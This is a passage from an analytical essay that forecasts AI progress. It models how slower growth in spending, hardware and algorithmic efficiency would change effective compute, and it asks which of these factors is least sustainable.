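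The model's main weakness is that it treats experimental compute as the only input to research, so it rules out by assumption that AI labour could keep progress going. Adding human researchers as an input changes little. By a rough calculation, halving compute growth would then slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

AI systems that do AI research could have a larger effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which established the seven-month trend, predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. It also forecast that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. The more the acceleration at Anthropic comes from AI labour rather than experiments, the more it supports this milder forecast over the compute-based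 model.

### If spending growth falls to 1.5× a year

If spending growth fell from 3.5× to 1.5× a year while hardware kept improving 1.43× a year and algorithms 3×, effective compute would grow about 6.4× a year instead of 15×.

| Scenario | Spending | Hardware | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 3.5× | 1.43× | 3× | 15× | 2.6 years |
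| Spending slows | 1.5× | 1.43× | 3× | 6.4× | 3.7 years |
| Spending and algorithms slow | 1.5× | 1.43× | 1.6× | 3.4× | 5.6 years |
| Hardware stops improving | 3.5× | 1× | 3× | 10.5× | 2.9 years |
| Algorithms make up for spending | 1.5× | 1.43× | 7× | 15× | 2.6 years |

The third row uses the rate of algorithmic progress for runs of a fixed, small size. The model by Whitfill and his co-authors gives almost the same result by a different method. Training compute in this scenario grows 2.1× a year instead of 5×, so its logarithmic growth rate is about 47% of what it was. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, algorithms improve about 1.7× a year and effective compute grows about 3.6× a year.

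In the second row, the slowdown doesn't affect algorithmic progress, which is probably too optimistic unless AI does much more of the research. To fully offset the slowdown, algorithms would have to improve 7× a year. Some estimates for recent years are that high, but nobody has observed such a pace while budgets were growing slowly.

Hardware matters least of the three sources. Even if chips stopped improving in performance per dollar, effective compute would still grow faster than if spending growth slowed to 1.5× a year.

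### Which part outruns what sustains it?

A factor can't keep growing faster than whatever pays for it or supplies it. The table applies this test to all three:

| Factor | Yearly growth | What sustains it | Its yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 3.5× | Capital expenditure of the four largest cloud companies | about 1.8× |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.43× | Total spending on AI chips | 1.6× in 2025 |
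| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | Research staff and compute | about 3× |

Spending is the least sustainable, since it can outrun capital expenditure for only a few years.

Funding for hardware has kept up with its progress, since the market that pays for chip development has been growing faster than the chips' performance per dollar. Hardware progress could still slow for technical reasons, because a larger research budget doesn't guarantee smaller transistors or cheaper memory. But of the three sources of progress, hardware needs the least growth in the resources that sustain it.

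Algorithmic progress has only kept pace with research effort, so it is more vulnerable than hardware progress. It also depends on the spending in the first row of the table, because the same budgets pay for experiments and final runs. A developer could protect research by limiting the size of its largest run, but it would give up some of the gains that appear only at scale.

The judgement on spending would change if revenue, rather than capital expenditure, turned out to be the constraint. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue kept growing faster than 3.5× a year, as it did in 2025, and lenders and chip makers kept up, growth in spending could last longer than the recent rate of algorithmic progress.

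Algorithmic progress could also slow first if the gains at Anthropic turn out to be temporary and limited to tasks that are easy to check. The most useful evidence would come from a developer whose research compute stopped growing for a year or more. If its algorithms still improved 3× a year, that would be a strong reason to think progress could continue through a slowdown in spending. If the rate fell to 1.6× or less, the third row of the scenario table would be the better forecast.
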